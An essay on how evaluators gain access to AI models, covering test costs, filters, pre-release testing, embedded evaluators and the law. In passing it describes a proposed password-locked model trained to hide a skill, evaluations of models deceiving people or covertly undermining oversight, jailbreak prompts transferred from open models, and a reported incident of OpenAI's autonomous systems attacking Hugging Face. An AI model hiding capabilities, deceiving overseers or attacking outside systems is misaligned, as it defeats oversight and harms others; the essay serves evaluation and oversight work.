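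O'Neil and Casper and colleagues mostly ask different questions. O'Neil asks whether a system is harming people in use, such as when a hospital algorithm treats Black patients badly. An auditor with good records can answer this without examining the model's internals. Casper and colleagues also ask what a system could do when given inputs nobody has tried, or after someone has fine-tuned it, and there are no records of those cases.

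A company that has used a model to calculate invoices for a year is in O'Neil's position because it can measure the error rate on its own invoices. Knowing whether the network computes running sums would add little. Someone who claims that no prompt could make the model multiply eight-digit numbers faces the harder problem that Casper and colleagues describe. O'Neil's method also needs more than an API, because she gets her data from the companies that use the algorithms, sometimes because a regulator insists. An outsider with only an API has no records of how the system treated anyone.

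### Open-weight models as stand-ins

With an open-weight model, a tester gets most of these levels of access at once. They can measure the probability of any text, read all the reasoning, record the internal activity and train the model further, and nobody can change or withdraw their copy, though the training data may still be secret. Testers without the hardware can rent it. For example, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that can adjust every parameter of models such as Llama 3.1.

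Results from an open model only partly apply to a closed one, because the two usually differ in size, training data and later training. On multiplication, for example, Bai and colleagues' small networks scored below 1 percent after ordinary training, but they cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95 percent after fine-tuning. Hidden knowledge also varied widely among the three similarly sized open models that Gekhman and colleagues tested. A measurement on one would have been a poor estimate for the others, and may be a worse one for a much larger closed model.

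Methods carry over from open models to closed ones better than measurements do, because the tester can check them on the closed model. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from prompts that researchers had developed using the weights of open models. Similarly, a tester could use an open model to find a promising layout for multiplication problems and then try it on the closed one, where a success would be valid regardless of where the idea came from.

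An open model could also supply the positive control missing from the eight-digit test. The tester could try to train one to multiply eight-digit numbers in one pass, perhaps by gradually removing the intermediate steps from the training examples, and then train it to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password. A colleague who doesn't know the password would then repeat the prompt search that failed on the closed model. Even if the search found the skill, the closed model might have failed for reasons unrelated to a password.

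## Who is able to run such tests

Anyone with a payment card can run the six-digit multiplication test. The plan needed at most 2,700 calls. If each used 400 tokens and the provider charged $5 per million tokens, the test would cost about $5.40. OpenAI kept Marcus and Davis waiting for access to GPT-3 in 2020, but today they could open an account and start within minutes.

Other tests cost thousands of dollars or run into the provider's filters, and some models have no public API at all.

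### What tests cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The benchmarks covered programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Repeating each run ten times to measure how much the results vary would have cost about $400,000.

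OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered academics up to $1,000 in API credits. At $1.84 a run, that pays for about 540 runs, or 60 for each of nine models. With 60 runs, a success rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to separate most of the leading models.

Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The cost of a particular test can fall much faster or slower than that average. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

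A year later, the $40,000 set of agent tests would cost about $3,100 if prices fell at the average rate. But this assumes the tester will accept any model that reaches the old scores. Someone who wants to know what the newest model can do has to pay that model's price.

Agent tests are also getting longer. AISI raised its token limit on hacking tasks 20-fold, to 50 million, and the best models then handled much longer tasks. If agent benchmark runs grew as much, the $3,100 would become about $62,000, more than the original price. So the fall in prices mostly helps people who want to repeat old tests or run short ones.

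Providers also cap the number of requests and tokens an account can use per minute, and new accounts usually get low caps. Suppose a tester is limited to 500,000 tokens a minute and wants to run 71 hacking tasks five times each. If every run used its full 50 million tokens, the test would take almost 25 days, and the provider might replace the model before the test finished.

Some researchers will no longer have to pay to use OpenAI's models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI Will Provide Free AI Models To Select Researchers*, reported in July that the ChatGPT for Academic Researchers programme would start with 10,000 participants that summer. The programme could add a lot of evidence from people who know their subjects well. But OpenAI selects the participants, and free use doesn't by itself remove filters or give access to unreleased models.

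### Identity checks, terms and filters

Since 2025, OpenAI has required some API customers to verify their organisation with a government-issued ID before they can use certain models. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their APIs in China, so a laboratory in Shanghai has no official way to test their models.

Customers also have to accept terms of use. Both companies forbid using the replies to develop competing models and restrict attempts to get around safeguards, which some safety tests involve. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such rules discourage honest research because people fear losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies to promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

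The filters most hinder people who test for dangerous skills. A biologist who wants to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus has to ask it for that help. An attacker would send the same prompt, and the provider can't tell from the text who wrote it. It is reasonable for providers to block both, because answering an attacker could lead to deaths, while blocking a test means learning less about the model.

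Blocked questions still leave the results incomplete. Suppose a tester sends 100 questions, the filter blocks 40, and the model gets 30 of the other 60 right. Without the filter, the model might have answered none or all of the blocked questions correctly, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, before counting chance error. The blocked questions are probably the most dangerous ones, so the 50 percent score on the rest is a poor guide to them.

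One answer is to check who the tester is. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals more freedom to do such work if they verify their identity. This is fairer than blocking everyone, but it lets the company decide who counts as a legitimate tester.

### Testing before release

A few organisations can test models before their public release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and whether the model would deceive people or undermine oversight.

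Governments have their own testers. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the leading companies have voluntarily let it test models before release. This arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The official reason, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

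The case for that order is reasonable. A model that is good at finding security flaws could find them in American hospitals and power stations, and defenders need time to fix them. Giving more people the model during that time increases the risk of a leak. But Britain also has systems to protect, and the delay could leave its experts less time to find a fault the American testers had missed.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

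On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, notes that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had gone on sale on 22 September, so the institute could have tested them through the API like any other customer. But it would have missed the chance to test them in the weeks before release, when a developer can still act on what testers find. The institute did not have this option with Mythos 5.1.

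The American tests are hard for outsiders to judge. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) describes a government framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release, and says almost nobody knows what is in it. The government handed over 132 pages of records after the campaign group Protect Democracy sued, but Marcus says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

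### Evaluators inside the companies

Even evaluators who are allowed to test a finished model shortly before release can learn only so much from it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

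In September 2026, after that attack, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how this should work. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the forum as a coalition whose members include METR. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

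1. The evaluators are independent, control what they write, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security.
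4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff, except where this would expose customers' data.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and two of the evaluators published their own accounts.

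| Organisation | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and later the monitoring systems | Versions saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
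| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | A handful of models with their full reasoning, and selected internal tests |

These projects mostly concern what models tend to do, but this kind of access would also help testers find out what models can do. For example, a tester with versions of a model saved during training could check whether it had a skill before the developer trained it to refuse.

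The four arrangements also differ in purpose. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He was pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

### The dispute over the terms

Transluce agrees with that conclusion about its own project, saying in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December 2026, and OpenAI has to approve each staff member. They can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether they get it.

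Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. But Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, later complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

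Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal messages. She argued that employees are the people who can tell evaluators what they have overlooked. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

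OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review.

The companies have good reasons for some limits. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the developer can never take them back. Each additional person with access is another target for spies. Internal messages contain customers' data, personal matters and plans useful to competitors. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's training methods to another.

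GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats security as a reason to bring evaluators inside AI companies, because they can see more on a company's premises, under its controls, than the company could safely send out. The paper recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. OpenAI and Transluce's six-week pilot falls far short of this, but they intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

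OpenAI can see Transluce's report before it is published and ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI can ask for much more to be removed than the forum's letter would allow. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions, and the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

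Apollo's terms are narrower in that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It makes sense to check an engineer's offhand remark, which may be wrong or out of date, but having OpenAI do the checking is a problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

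OpenAI also wants time to repair problems before evaluators publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies the same chance. A report explaining how to get past a filter on biological weapons would help attackers if the method still worked. That risk justifies delaying publication, but not omitting the finding once OpenAI has fixed the fault.

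The most far-reaching restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may not want competitors to know how far ahead these models are, and a single test score could reveal this. But the public has no other way to test them, so outsiders don't get the results they most need from evaluators.

Independence can also suffer without any written restriction. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. He also thinks the standard can't deal with the pressure of wanting to be invited back. An evaluator with full rights on paper may still lose access to the next model after writing a harsh report.

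Anthropic's plans, like OpenAI's, have met with doubts. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

Better access terms alone would not make the results useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how companies' promises of access can produce useful results. Even an evaluator inside OpenAI has to state a claim, choose a fair sample of cases and find a grader that works. An evaluator may learn less about a model from 10,000 transcripts that the company selected than from 300 drawn at random. Even with complete access to GPT-4's weights, 500 primes would not have been a fair test of whether the model could recognise primes.

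### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. The Commission may do this if a company's documents don't show whether the company is following the law, or to investigate a powerful model that could pose a risk across the EU. It can do the work itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

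Academics and journalists can't use this power. It is also of little use for testing models that companies keep to themselves, because the Act exempts research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market.

The United States relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to bring in an independent external auditor and to have a committee of each company's board review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open turning the steps into law later. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation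 of self-regulation.

In December the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring their auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for safety controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors are to check whether a company's controls work, which they could do without measuring what its models can do.

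California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require the developer to give any evaluator access. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory.

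### How access shapes the published record

Researchers publish most about the models they can afford and access, which may explain part of the lag that Gringras and Salahshoor measured. Studies that need a model's weights, such as the work on hidden knowledge, rely even more on small open models. Readers interested in the newest closed models often have to extrapolate from studies of other models.

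The public record on hazardous skills depends on a few government institutes and contractors, and on the developers themselves. Other people can rarely check their work, even if it is excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor found the fault in the prime-number test because they could call the same two snapshots of GPT-4. If a contractor puts secret biology questions to a version of a model without safeguards and reports that the model failed, nobody else can try a better prompt or check whether the grader rejected good answers.

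Companies use their strongest models internally before offering them through a public API, and some models never get one. Without an API, outsiders have to rely on the developer, or on someone the developer has given access, for information about a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models, full reasoning text and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public version, which included information that readers could not have learned otherwise.

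When companies must approve what evaluators publish, the published record can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If evaluators make 20 reassuring findings and 20 worrying ones, and companies approve all of the first group and half of the second, two thirds of the published findings will be reassuring. There is no evidence that companies do this, and Apollo's terms forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But readers can't rule it out from the published findings alone, so it helps to know what the evaluators asked for and didn't get. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved, which it declined, and how this affected the conclusions.
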